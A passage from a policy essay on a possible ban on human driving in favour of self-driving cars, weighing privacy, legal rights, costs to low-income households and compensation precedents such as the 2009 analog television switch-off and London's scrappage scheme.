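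Gillespie makes the related argument that a government should not make people give up their privacy to travel. He proposes that legislatures require companies to remove identifying details from journey data. This would help, but removing names does not make location data anonymous, because a record of a car leaving the same house each morning identifies its passenger almost as well as a name does. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of 1.5 million phone users.

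Robotaxi companies can also refuse to serve an area. Waymo stopped serving downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, after people set several of its cars on fire. The decision was sensible, and people could still drive themselves to the protests. Under a mandate, the same decision might keep many people from reaching a protest.

The Constitution would usually not help riders banned by a robotaxi company, because it restrains governments and not private firms. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company cut off a woman's supply without a hearing. She argued that a regulated company with a near-monopoly should have to respect due process, and the Supreme Court disagreed. A banned rider would be in the same position unless officials had ordered the ban. A legislature could fill the gap by giving riders a right to service,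 and to reasons and an appeal when a company turns them away.

### An American amendment and a German rule

Existing constitutional rights protect driving only weakly, so some people want new ones. Cooke proposed an amendment to the US Constitution, which Reason quotes: "Congress shall make no law restricting adults from driving licensed vehicles." An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Cooke's wording would restrain only Congress, but the states license drivers and write traffic laws. It would also protect only "licensed vehicles", so a state could get round it by refusing to register cars with steering wheels. A statute would be more practical but easier to repeal. California's failed SB 1315, for example, would have protected manual control in cars that people already own.

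Germany has a more careful statement of the objection, although it has no legal force. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, published twenty rules for automated driving. Under the sixth rule, introducing such systems may be an ethical duty if they can reduce harm, but a legal duty to use fully automated transport is ethically questionable if it involves "submission to technological imperatives". The rule also warns against reducing people to mere parts of a network.

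The word "if" leaves room for disagreement. A supporter of a mandate could say that a law passed to save pedestrians serves people, not technology. An opponent could reply that a passenger who can't choose the route, override the car or travel without it has become part of the network, however good the reason. The commission also objected to making automated transport unavoidable in practice. That objection would apply even in a country where human driving remained legal but insurance had become unaffordable, a situation American constitutional law would hardly restrict. If a German court considered a mandate, lawyers would probably connect the commission's rule to the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, but the court would not have to follow the commission.

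### Swiss votes on an offline life

Swiss voters have decided several times whether to guarantee a right to live offline. In June 2023, voters in the canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life, to their constitution, with 94% in favour. Neuchâtel adopted a similar right in 2024 with more than 90% in favour.

Zurich voters, by contrast, rejected an initiative on digital integrity on 30 November 2025, with 74.61% against, as Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads* reports. The Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns on digital rights, had proposed it. The text, in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), included a right to an offline life and a right not to be judged by a machine. De Boer's *The right to be offline* reports that supporters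 argued that putting everything online, including public transport tickets, disadvantaged children and the elderly. Voters also rejected a milder counter-proposal, without the right to an offline life, with 55.63% against.

Even Geneva's version would not give anyone a right to drive, because road traffic law in Switzerland is federal, but it could affect how a mandate worked. Someone without a smartphone might argue that a public transport service they could book only through an app denied them an offline life, and the canton would then have to provide a telephone number or a stop where people could board without booking.

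The same Zurich ballot included a more direct test of how people vote on driving. With 56.77% in favour, the canton's voters took away the power of the cities of Zurich and Winterthur to set a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on their main roads. Both cities voted to keep that power. Supporters of the lower limit said it would make the streets safer and quieter, while the canton's government worried that it would slow buses and ambulances. If suburban and rural voters would not accept slower driving in the cities, they are unlikely to accept a ban on human driving.

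Swiss voters have protected older options more when the alternative seemed likely to become compulsory. In March 2026 they clearly approved a counter-proposal on the national currency and the supply of cash, according to the research institute gfs.bern (2026). The government's electronic identity card (e-ID) passed with only 50.4% of the vote in September 2025, after the government promised that it would remain optional.

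Opponents of the card now want that promise in the constitution. La Télé's *Les opposants à l'e-ID lancent une initiative pour encadrer le numérique* (2026) reports that they launched a federal initiative on 17 November 2026. It would guarantee access to services without an e-ID and bar the state from using the card's data to monitor people's behaviour. Roland Koller, one of the organisers, said he trusted the present government but wanted the promise to hold for decades. The committee comes from circles that opposed the Covid-19 restrictions. It has until 17 May 2028 to collect 100,000 signatures.

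## Finding out who could not afford the change

Courts would probably uphold a ban on human driving even if many people couldn't afford the alternative, so a legislature has to find out for itself who those people are, preferably before it votes. For each household it needs four figures: the miles travelled in a year (m), the price per mile of the substitute (p), the yearly cost of the present car that the household would stop paying (C) and its income (Y). The extra burden is then:

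(p × m − C) ÷ Y

A household with an income of $60,000 that now spends $5,000 a year on its car, and would spend $8,000 on robotaxis, has an extra burden of 5% of its income. Some households have no robotaxi price to use in this calculation, because no company serves their road or because they can't use the service. An average that left them out would understate the harm, so a legislature should count them separately.

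### Old cars and their owners

A Toyota executive told reporters on 2 December 2026 that the average vehicle on American roads is 13 years old, a record (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). In 2008 the average was 10.4 years. Herald Economy (2026), a Korean newspaper, attributes the rise to expensive new cars, high interest on car loans and better durability. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) reports that 26% of vehicles in a 2022 household survey were under five years old and 44% were at least ten.

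The poorest people tend to own the oldest cars. In the 2017 edition of that survey, cars averaged 13 years old in households with incomes under $25,000 and 8.9 years old in households with incomes over $100,000, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2018). If a car loses about 15% of its value each year, that gap alone makes the poorer household's car worth about half as much as a richer household's car of the same model. A legislature could replace this estimate with the car values that families report in the survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

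Poorer households also have fewer cars to lose. In 2022, households in the poorest fifth owned an average of one vehicle, while those with incomes above roughly $245,000 owned 2.6, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. A rich household could give up its oldest car with little trouble, but most poor households with a car would have none left.

### What the substitutes cost

The average new vehicle sold for more than $51,000 in autumn 2026, and some buyers were taking longer loans to afford one (Rubin, 2026, *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S*). Households can't yet buy a driverless car, so its price can only be estimated. Waymo's co-chief executive said in 2024 that the equipment on one of its cars could cost as much as $100,000, while the Chinese company Baidu says its whole robotaxi costs under $30,000 to build. *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence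 of autonomous vehicles*, an article first published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, estimates that even in mass production the self-driving hardware alone would cost three times as much as the cars that low-income households now drive.

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, studied fares in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports averages of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. Tesla's price was about $3.20 a mile, and Axios thinks the company is probably subsidising it. Obi (2026) adds that Tesla's Bay Area cars still had a human safety driver, so the cheapest fare in the study was not the price of a driverless ride. Sherwood News reports that Waymo used to charge 30 to 40% more than Uber and Lyft, but that this gap has nearly disappeared on longer trips because Waymo cut its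 prices while the other two raised theirs.

Those averages come mostly from short city rides, on which the charge for starting the trip makes each mile expensive, so a legislature studying whole households needs the fare formula. The price-guide site ThePricer lists Waymo's Las Vegas fare as $9.49 plus $1.23 a mile and 45 cents a minute, and Tesla's Austin fare in March 2026 as $3 plus $1.40 a mile. Both companies can change these prices at any time.

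Fares matter only where a company operates, which for Waymo means parts of 15 cities. The expansion Lambert describes was large for Waymo, but the nearly 250 square miles it added in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area equal about a quarter of 1% of the roughly 100,000 square miles of urban land in the United States. A map of service areas also overstates how many people can use the service. Someone who lives inside the area but works five miles beyond its edge can't commute by robotaxi, so a legislature should count trips that start and end inside it.

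### One household's budget

A household with an income of $25,000 might drive 10,000 miles a year in a paid-off, 13-year-old car worth about $5,500. At 25 miles to the gallon and $3.50 a gallon, petrol would cost $1,400 a year. Repairs and tyres would add $1,200, basic liability insurance $1,000 and registration $200, for a total of $3,800, or 38 cents a mile.

Suppose the household makes the same journeys by robotaxi, as 1,000 ten-mile trips of 25 minutes each. Under Tesla's Austin formula, each trip costs $3 + 10 × $1.40 = $17. Under Waymo's Las Vegas formula, it costs $9.49 + 10 × $1.23 + 25 × $0.45, or about $33.

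The last two rows of the table assume that the household could buy a self-driving car for $30,000 or $50,000, with a six-year loan at 8% interest and no deposit. The payments come to about $6,300 or $10,500 a year. Electricity, servicing, registration and the fuller insurance that lenders require add another $3,000.

| Way of travelling 10,000 miles | Cost in a year | Cost per mile | Share of a $25,000 income |
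|---|---|---|---|
| Paid-off used car | $3,800 | $0.38 | 15% |
| Robotaxi at Tesla's Austin price | $17,000 | $1.70 | 68% |
| Robotaxi at Waymo's Las Vegas price | $33,000 | $3.30 | 132% |
| Self-driving car bought for $30,000 | $9,300 | $0.93 | 37% |
| Self-driving car bought for $50,000 | $13,500 | $1.35 | 54% |

With the cheaper robotaxi, the household's extra burden is ($17,000 − $3,800) ÷ $25,000, or 53% of its income. The $30,000 car looks much better, and once the loan was paid off it would cost about as much to run as the old car does now. But few lenders would lend a household with this income enough for the $50,000 car, because the payments would take 42% of its pre-tax earnings.

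A legislature that looked only at people below the poverty line would miss most of those who would struggle to pay. The Center for Neighborhood Technology, a Chicago research group, considers transport affordable at 15% of income. At Tesla's price, 10,000 miles would cost that share of a household income of about $113,000, and roughly six in ten American households earn less.

### Why a car already owned is hard to beat

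The comparison is even less favourable to the robotaxi than the table suggests. The household pays for insurance and registration whether or not it drives, so one more ten-mile trip in its own car costs about $2.60 ($1.40 for petrol and perhaps $1.20 for wear), compared with $17 for the robotaxi. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that people who own a car they can't or won't part with will probably compare a fare with the cost of one more trip in that car. Robotaxis could therefore become much cheaper and still attract few of these owners.

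A mandate changes the comparison because it stops the owner from driving at all. The household then saves the full $3,800, but that is 38 cents a mile and covers little of a $1.70 fare.

Robotaxis save money for people who seldom travel by car. Owning the old car costs $1,200 a year even if it is never driven, but each mile in it costs $1.44 less than Tesla's fare. The two options cost the same at $1,200 ÷ $1.44, or about 830 miles a year. If the owner also pays $100 a month for parking, they cost the same at about 1,670 miles. A retired person in a city who drives to the shops once a week might be better off selling the car now, even without a mandate.

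Some people want a cheap used car but can't raise the money for one. *Regulating Robotaxis* compares them to bus passengers who buy single tickets because they can't pay for a monthly pass upfront, even though the pass is cheaper overall. For these would-be car buyers, a service that charges by the trip is an improvement even at a high price per mile, particularly if their alternative is an old car that often breaks down.

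### People a national average hides

About 66 million Americans, one in five, live in rural areas, where robotaxi companies have the least reason to operate. A company earns money only while someone is riding, and a car that collects a passenger 30 miles outside town drives those 30 miles empty. *Regulating Robotaxis* also points to the cost of depots, mapping and local staff, which a company can spread over many more riders in a large city. Yet rural roads accounted for about 41% of US crash deaths in 2023, so the people a mandate could protect most are also the furthest from having robotaxis to replace their own driving.

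Other people live within a service area but can't book a ride. In 2023 about 5.6 million households, 4.2% of the total, had no bank account, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Surveys by the Pew Research Center find that about one in ten adults, and more than one in five people over 65, have no smartphone. These barriers are much cheaper to overcome than distance. A state could require companies to take bookings by telephone and accept prepaid cards that people buy with cash.

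A shared car also can't do everything an owned car does. Construction alone employs about 8 million Americans, many of whom carry tools to work. A plumber needs somewhere to keep pipes and spare parts between calls. Parents keep child seats in their cars, and *Regulating Robotaxis* mentions mobility aids too. Some people live in their vehicles. Los Angeles County's 2020 count estimated that about 19,000 people were sleeping in cars, vans and motorhomes. The city of Los Angeles limits street parking in one place to 72 hours, so if nobody could legally drive these vehicles, their occupants could lose their only shelter.

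People who drive for a living would lose an income as well as a car. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks, 1.5 million delivery drivers, more than half a million bus drivers and over 400,000 drivers of taxis, shuttles and hired cars. The total, roughly 4.7 million, probably misses many people who drive part-time for Uber or Lyft. A mandate limited to city streets would reach taxi drivers well before it reached long-distance truckers. It would affect delivery drivers less than it first seems, because someone still has to carry the parcel to the door.

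Ride-hailing drivers are especially vulnerable. Many use their own cars, and *Regulating Robotaxis* cites research suggesting that some earn less than the minimum wage after expenses. A ban would end their work and make their cars nearly worthless on the same day, and some drivers might still owe money on their car loans.

Robotaxis create some jobs. In November 2023 Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, to clean and charge the cars and help them remotely. If a car that runs all day does the work of two drivers, replacing drivers at that ratio would mean a net loss of only half a job per car. But fares can't fall far while each car needs that many workers, so a minister who promises both cheap rides and plenty of new jobs probably can't deliver both.

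### Who is harmed by waiting

Poorer people have the most to lose from both a mandate and the present system. US death certificates record education but not income, so researchers often use schooling as a stand-in. Sam Harper, Thomas Charters and Erin Strumpf reported in 2015 that in 1995, Americans with the least education died in crashes at 2.4 times the rate of those with the most. By 2010 the ratio had risen to 4.3. Crash deaths had fallen overall, but safer cars and roads had mostly helped people who were already safer.

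Old cars explain part of this gap. In a 2013 analysis of fatal crashes, NHTSA found that, compared with drivers of cars no more than three years old, drivers were 32% more likely to die in cars aged 12 to 14 years and 71% more likely in cars at least 18 years old. *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* adds that poor neighbourhoods often have worse roads and fewer hospitals equipped for serious injuries. Software would not improve access to these hospitals, and it's unclear how much of the gap would close if everyone rode in the same new cars. But a safety measure that reaches rich neighbourhoods first, as new technology usually does, could widen the gap again.

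Many people also can't drive now, including roughly 30 million American adults who have no licence. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 14.3% of people aged 18 to 64 with a disability that limits travel lived in a household without a vehicle in 2022, compared with 4.9% of other people that age. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Lack of Reliable Transportation for Daily Living* reports that 5.7% of adults, or about 15 million people, lacked reliable transport that year. Bob Kelly, who runs a foundation for older people in San Diego, calls transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults" in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

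Allowing robotaxis already helps these people, and a ban on driving could help them further. When more people request rides, each car travels a shorter distance to its next passenger, so the company's costs fall and it can serve quieter areas. But a city might then cut its bus routes. Some disabled people depend on a bus driver's help, and public transport has to meet stricter accessibility rules than private robotaxis do.

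If a city has 100 road deaths a year and software would prevent half of them, each year of delay in requiring it would mean 50 more deaths, minus those that the voluntary switch to robotaxis would have prevented anyway. Some of the dead would be poor pedestrians who have no car to give up and would never pay a robotaxi fare. The requirement would give poor people without cars safer streets at no cost to them, but those who depend on an old car would pay for much of the improvement.

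A legislature can compare the safety gain with the cost by putting both in dollars per mile. NHTSA estimated that crashes did about $1.37 trillion of harm in 2019, counting lost life and health as well as economic costs. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles that year, so the harm was about 42 cents a mile. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate. If software prevented the same share of the harm, each mile switched from a human driver to software would prevent about 34 cents of harm. The figure is probably higher for low-income drivers in old cars. If their driving does twice the average harm, it would be about 69 cents.

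At Tesla's price, the household in the table would pay $1.32 more per mile than it does now, about two to four times what the added safety is worth. The $30,000 car would add 55 cents a mile, less than the added safety is worth to the riskier driver but more than it is worth to the average one. On these rough figures, a mandate that forced poor households into robotaxis in 2026 would cost more than it saved, but one that came after cheap self-driving cars were available might not. Even then, the household would pay the extra 55 cents a mile while much of the benefit went to other people on the road, which is the main argument for helping it with public money.

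### How an estimate goes wrong

Fares may not fall far enough for everyone to afford the change, even though drivers receive about 75 to 80% of the base fare for an Uber or Lyft ride in New York. That money also pays for the driver's car, its upkeep and some of the insurance, which a robotaxi company has to buy for itself.

Robotaxi fares have to cover at least the cost of the car. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 with no more than about 4,000 cars, or at least 50,000 miles per car per year. Suppose a robotaxi lasts 250,000 miles, which is five years or less at that rate, and carries a paying passenger for half of them, roughly Waymo's record in California. A company with $100,000 of equipment on each car would then need 80 cents per paid mile to recover that cost, about twice the 38 cents a mile that a paid-off old car costs in total. At Baidu's $30,000 for the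 whole vehicle, it would need 24 cents. Electricity at 5 cents a mile adds 10 cents, since the car drives two miles for each paid one. That leaves only 4 cents for staff, cleaning, insurance and profit if the fare is to match the old car's cost. Fares will probably keep falling, but they would get that low only if nearly every cost were favorable.

Sharing rides would help more than most technical improvements, because two passengers can split one fare. At Tesla's price each would pay about 85 cents a mile, still more than twice the cost of the old car. People also dislike shared rides, and Lyft largely abandoned them in 2023. *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* points out that the uncertain arrival times of shared rides are hardest on low-paid workers, whose employers seldom tolerate lateness.

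A forecast could also be too pessimistic. *Regulating Robotaxis* raises the possibility of kits that would let owners convert their existing cars. Nobody sells a kit that makes an ordinary car fully driverless. If a safe one cost $5,000, the loan payments would be about $1,050 a year, and the household in the table could comply for an extra 4% of its income.

An estimate that counts only car owners is wrong in a different way, because it misses the many people without cars who travel in someone else's. For example, a count based on vehicle registrations would leave out an elderly man whose daughter drives him to dialysis three times a week. Under the ban, he would need about 300 robotaxi trips a year. The count would also leave out the people without cars who would gain. A household travel survey that asks who was in the car on each trip would include both groups.

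A mandate can push used-car prices in either direction. If a sales ban raised them by 30%, a household replacing its $5,500 car would pay $1,650 more, nearly 7% of a $25,000 income. An estimate based on new-car prices would leave out this cost, even though poorer families mostly buy used cars. If a nationwide ban on use reduced the same car's value to $700 in scrap, the household would lose $4,800, or 19% of its income, and would then have to pay for rides.

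The supply of used self-driving cars matters just as much, and it would grow slowly. Owners scrap only about 4.5% of vehicles a year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). At that rate, half of today's vehicles would still be on the road in 15 years. Robotaxis would add few cheap cars to the market, because a fleet car would reach 200,000 miles in about four years. Even if every new car sold from 2030 could drive itself, a family that buys 13-year-old cars would not find a self-driving one until 2043.

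## Helping people pay for the change

A government that ended human driving before cheap used self-driving cars existed could help people pay for the switch. Courts would rarely require compensation, because most versions of a ban would not count as takings, but a legislature could choose to provide it for other reasons. The closest American precedent is the end of analog television in 2009, when a change in the law disabled equipment that people already owned. Schemes for replacing old cars suggest how much such help would cost for vehicles.

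### Why pay when no court requires it

When cities let Uber compete with taxis, medallions lost most of their value and the courts awarded their owners nothing. In *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing*, Suska agreed that the owners had no good constitutional claim but argued that legislatures might do well to pay them anyway.

A government that has to pay for the losses it causes will consider them before it acts. The usual objection is that governments seldom collect anything from the people who gain from a new rule, so having to compensate those who lose would make them too cautious. Suska replied that a city could collect from those who gained from Uber by adding a small charge to each ride, then give the money to taxi medallion owners, whose names it already had on file. Massachusetts did something similar in 2016, when it charged 20 cents a ride and set aside five cents to help the taxi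 industry.

Payment can also speed up a change in the law. People who expect an uncompensated loss will lobby for delay, which postpones any good the new rule would do. Suppose a ban on human driving would prevent 50 deaths a year in one city. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the deaths that a year's delay failed to prevent would be valued at more than $650 million. That is enough to give 65,000 drivers $10,000 each. Suska admitted that promising some money could backfire by encouraging people to lobby for more.

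His last argument is that people will invest less if they fear that the government may wipe out their property without paying. But if they knew the state would cover their losses, they would invest too much. Suska proposed surprising people with the payment after they had already invested. That would be hard with cars, because legislators would debate a ban in public for years. They could instead limit payments to people who owned their cars before the bill appeared.

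How much compensation owners should get depends partly on whether they paid less because of the risk. In July 2012, a Chicago medallion brought in $18,200 a year in lease payments. If that income had been as safe as a government bond paying 2.59%, the medallion would have been worth $18,200 ÷ 0.0259, or about $702,000. Medallions sold for about $360,000, and Suska concluded that the price already reflected risks such as a change in the rules. Paying buyers $702,000 would have compensated them for a risk that had lowered the price they paid. Hardly anyone expects a ban in 2026, so people buying ordinary cars get no such discount and have a better claim to the full value.

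Every new law leaves someone worse off, and no government can compensate them all. Suska would pay compensation where officials can identify both the losers and the winners at low cost. States can identify car owners from registration records. The winners from a ban on human driving are harder to charge, because many are pedestrians and cyclists who may never buy a driverless ride.

### The end of analog television

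American television stations had broadcast in analog for more than sixty years. Digital signals need less of the radio spectrum, and Congress wanted the spare channels for mobile phone companies and emergency services. In 1997 it set a deadline of the end of 2006, with exceptions, for stations to stop broadcasting in analog. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 replaced that with a firm date of 17 February 2009. Kruger (2009), in *The Transition to Digital Television*, explained to Congress that people who watched an old television with an antenna would lose every full-power station unless they bought a converter box or a digital set, or subscribed to cable or satellite.

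Congress subsidised the cheapest of these options, the converter box. Each household could ask for two $40 coupons, each good towards one box, and Congress set aside up to $1.5 billion for the coupons and running costs. The money came from auctioning the vacated channels, which raised about $19 billion in 2008, so the scheme's budget was less than a tenth of the proceeds.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had less than two years to prepare. According to NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010), no shop sold a basic box at the expected price of about $50. The agency wrote a technical standard and gave manufacturers barely 12 months to meet it, though such products usually take 18. It eventually certified more than 190 models, and boxes sold for $40 to $70. A subsidy for self-driving cars would face a harder version of this problem,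 because no company yet sells them to households.

NTIA accepted applications from 1 January 2008 but mailed no coupons until 17 February, because each coupon expired after 90 days and the boxes had not reached the shops. By early March it had 6 million coupons to mail, and clearing most of them took until mid-May. GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008), a report from Congress's audit office, warned in September of a bigger rush to come, for which NTIA had no plan. Only 9% of households had asked for coupons by June, although up to 35% had at least one television without a cable or satellite connection.

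Demand surged in November and December, when 6.6 million households asked for 12.2 million coupons. On 4 January 2009 the programme reached its legal limit of $1.34 billion and began a waiting list. By 18 February the list held 4.2 million requests from 2.3 million households, according to NTIA (2009).

The programme reached its limit on coupon commitments before it ran out of cash. NTIA had to count $40 as committed for each coupon it mailed, and could reuse the money only if the coupon expired. The limit allowed for 33.5 million redeemed coupons, but people had redeemed only 24.1 million by 18 February, so nearly $380 million was committed to unredeemed coupons. TV Tech's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends* reports that, of 64.1 million coupons, people redeemed about 35 million and let almost 30 million expire. The redeemed coupons were worth about $1.4 billion, so the original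 budget was only about $60 million too small.

### The four-month delay

On 8 January 2009 President-elect Barack Obama's team asked Congress to consider postponing the switch-off. Supporters wanted time to fund the coupons, staff the call centres and fix reception problems. Opponents said viewers had heard one date for years, and stations would have to keep paying to run analog transmitters. Carlos Gutierrez, the outgoing commerce secretary, proposed keeping the date and letting NTIA commit another $250 million so it could mail the coupons at once.

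The Senate agreed to the delay unanimously. In the House, a vote of 258 to 168 on 28 January fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required, but the House passed a revised bill a week later. Obama signed it on 11 February, six days before the old deadline, which moved the deadline to 12 June. The economic stimulus law then gave the programme another $650 million, including $90 million for outreach, and NTIA cleared the waiting list on 21 March. By the end of 17 February, 637 stations, or 36% of full-power stations, had already stopped analog broadcasts, mostly in small markets.

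The delay probably halved the number of households that lost television. Nielsen, the audience research company, counted 4.4% of television households, or about 5 million, as completely unready on 15 February. On 12 June fewer than 2.5 million of the 114.5 million were unready, and by October only 0.5% were. NTIA calls the improvement a direct result of its coupons and publicity, but the figures don't prove this, because nobody knows how many of these households would have bought a box or a new set without help.

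### Who was not ready

The table combines figures from Kruger's report, which come from three surveys that measured different things at different times.

| Households | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 | High risk of losing all television, spring 2008 | 19% |
| Income of $50,000 to $100,000 | High risk of losing all television, spring 2008 | 14% |
| Income over $100,000 | High risk of losing all television, spring 2008 | 7% |
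| Someone aged 65 or over | Watched by antenna, early 2007 | 24% |
| Nobody aged 65 or over | Watched by antenna, early 2007 | 19% |
| Black | Completely unready, 10 May 2009 | 5.7% |
| Hispanic | Completely unready, 10 May 2009 | 4.9% |
| Asian | Completely unready, 10 May 2009 | 3.4% |
| White | Completely unready, 10 May 2009 | 2.3% |

After sixteen months of coupons, Black households were still more than twice as likely as white ones to be unready. GAO had seen signs of this in the first half of 2008, when people in mostly Black areas had redeemed 22% of their coupons, compared with 28% nationally. In mostly Hispanic areas, 20% of households had requested coupons, more than twice the national rate, and one advocacy group credited Spanish-language broadcasters for the high demand. These households had redeemed only 19% of their coupons, but just 4% had expired, so many were probably recent.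 In areas with many older residents, fewer households applied and 21% of their coupons expired.

A coupon didn't help someone who could not get to a shop or connect the box. NTIA later paid two groups to help with these tasks, and they assisted more than 350,000 people. The agency also defined households by postal address, which excluded nursing home residents until October 2008. A payment to registered car owners would similarly leave out people who travel in someone else's car.

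### Britain's help scheme

When Britain switched off analog television region by region between 2007 and 2012, it helped older and disabled people install the new equipment as well as pay for it. The BBC ran the scheme with £603 million from the television licence fee. People qualified if they were 75 or over, received certain disability benefits, were registered as blind or partially sighted, or had lived in a care home for at least six months. Most paid £40, and those on low-income benefits paid nothing. An installer converted one television, replaced the aerial if necessary and showed them how to use the equipment.

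About 1.3 million of the roughly 7 million people who qualified accepted help, and the scheme spent only about half of its budget. The government moved some of the unspent money to rural broadband. The low take-up doesn't show that the scheme failed, because most of those who didn't accept had already switched or could manage by themselves. The scheme cost roughly £230 for each person it helped, several times as much as an American coupon, but it reached people who could not have used one. It also shows that officials can overestimate demand as badly as NTIA underestimated the rush for coupons at the end of 2008.

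An older driver who gave up a car would need similar practical help. Someone would have to set up the account, explain how to book and perhaps check that a robotaxi could stop near the door.

### ATSC 3.0, a switch without a subsidy

Television stations now want to make another switch, from the digital standard ATSC 1.0 to its successor, ATSC 3.0. The new standard can carry sharper pictures and better-targeted emergency alerts, but most existing sets can't receive it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, has allowed them to use ATSC 3.0 since 2017 if they keep their main channel available in the old standard.

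In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to end full-power ATSC 1.0 broadcasts in the 55 largest markets by February 2028 and everywhere else by February 2030. The association also wanted every new television to have an ATSC 3.0 tuner. The FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), issued that October, proposed letting each station choose when to stop using the old standard, with no fixed end date. The FCC reasoned that stations depend on advertising and so will not abandon their viewers. It also asked whether stations should have to wait until a certain share of viewers had the new equipment.

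In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Consumer Reports, Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Bergmayer (2026) argued that viewers weren't ready for stations to drop the old signal. The country has about 125 million television households, but by the end of 2024 Americans had bought only about 14 million sets that can receive the new signal and 300,000 converters. Some of those sets can't show encrypted broadcasts. Bergmayer wanted the FCC to set readiness tests that viewers' equipment must meet before any station drops the old signal. He also asked for vouchers for low-income households, which broadcasters could fund. New America's *5/7 Joint Comments Opposing NAB Petition for a Mandatory Transition* complained in 2025 that viewers would bear a cost that Congress had subsidised for every household in the previous transition.

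The people at risk resemble those at risk in 2009. A 2025 survey quoted in Public Knowledge's *The FCC Wants to Let Broadcasters Turn Off Your TV* found antennas in 26% of homes with incomes under $50,000 and 9% of those with incomes over $100,000. According to ATSC (2026), the body that develops the standard, broadcasters cite a survey in which 81% of antenna users said they would buy a converter to keep their local stations. A group backed by station owners commissioned that survey, which covered only people aged 25 to 64 and so left out the older viewers who have relied most on antennas.

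Television makers oppose a compulsory tuner because of who would pay for it. In a filing described in NewscastStudio's *CTA urges FCC to reject ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate in new filing* (2026), their trade association said that about 8% of viewers rely only on an antenna. More than 80% of households would therefore pay for a feature they don't use. This would be a hidden subsidy from most television buyers to a minority, with no budget vote.

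Broadcasters could afford to help. By one estimate in the FCC's notice, they could earn $8.7 billion a year from sending data over the new signal. If the 8% who rely on an antenna are about 10 million households, a $100 voucher for each would cost $1 billion.

The dispute is unresolved. In a March 2026 letter, members of Congress urged the FCC to complete the move (Office of Rep. Alford, 2026). Butts (2026) reports in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* that by November the 2028 and 2030 deadlines had become "highly unlikely", and that low-power stations oppose any mandate for themselves. Tayloe and Daneman (2026) report in *Carr* that on 2 December the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0. The agency was also considering a rival 5G standard, an auction of the spectrum, or no action. An executive from the broadcaster Gray said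 at the same event that stations "desperately" need an end date because manufacturers are reluctant to commit without one.

### Cash for clunkers

In the summer of 2009 the US government offered drivers $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in an old car for a more economical one. The old car had to run, get no more than 18 miles per gallon and have been continuously registered and insured by the same owner for a year. Dealers then destroyed its engine. The programme, known as cash for clunkers, spent its first $1 billion in about a week. Congress added $2 billion, and when the scheme closed in late August it had paid about $2.85 billion for some 680,000 cars, or roughly $4,200 each.

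ArcaMax's *The EV transition isn't just about cars* says that the programme cut emissions only modestly for its cost. It also says, incorrectly, that drivers could use the money to buy used cars. The law covered only new ones, which limited who could benefit, because a household without savings or credit can't use a $4,500 voucher to buy a $20,000 car. Ted Gayer and Emily Parker of the Brookings Institution found in 2013 that participants had an average household income of about $69,000, compared with $77,000 for other buyers of new cars and about $63,000 for all households.

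Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West estimated that nearly 60% of the subsidies also went to people who would have bought a car anyway, even counting only purchases they would have made during the same two months. A scheme tied to a driving ban would likewise pay some people who were about to switch to robotaxis without help. The engine rule did keep the old cars from going to another driver, which a ban would need to do too.

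### London's scrappage payments

London charges £12.50 a day to drive an older, more polluting vehicle. Its Ultra Low Emission Zone began in the centre in 2019, spread to inner London in 2021 and has covered the whole city since August 2023. The charge generally applies to petrol cars from before 2006 and diesel cars from before September 2015. Owners can still drive these cars if they pay, but driving every day costs more than £4,500 a year, which is often more than the car is worth.

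For the 2023 expansion Mayor Sadiq Khan set up a £110 million scheme that paid up to £2,000 for scrapping a car. People could also take less cash plus one or two annual bus and tram passes, for a higher total value. At first the scheme was open only to people on certain benefits, disabled people, charities and small businesses. In July 2023 Khan's party narrowly failed to win a parliamentary by-election in Uxbridge, on London's western edge, where its opponents had campaigned against the charge. Two weeks later Khan opened the scheme to every Londoner with an affected car and raised the budget to £160 million, which later rose to £210 million.

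The scheme closed in September 2024 after approving payments for more than 50,000 vehicles, at a cost of nearly £200 million. Vans and wheelchair-accessible vehicles received larger grants, so the average was well above £2,000. The share of vehicles in London that met the standard rose from about 92% just before the expansion to about 96% a year later, though some owners would have replaced their cars anyway. Commuters from neighbouring counties paid the same charge but got no grant, and any city with an AI-only zone should expect complaints from commuters in the same position.

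London's £2,000 was about enough to buy a replacement car, because petrol cars from 2006 met the standard. A driver who has to replace an old car with a self-driving one has no cheap used model to buy.

### Cash, vouchers, equipment, fares or retrofits

| Form of help | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
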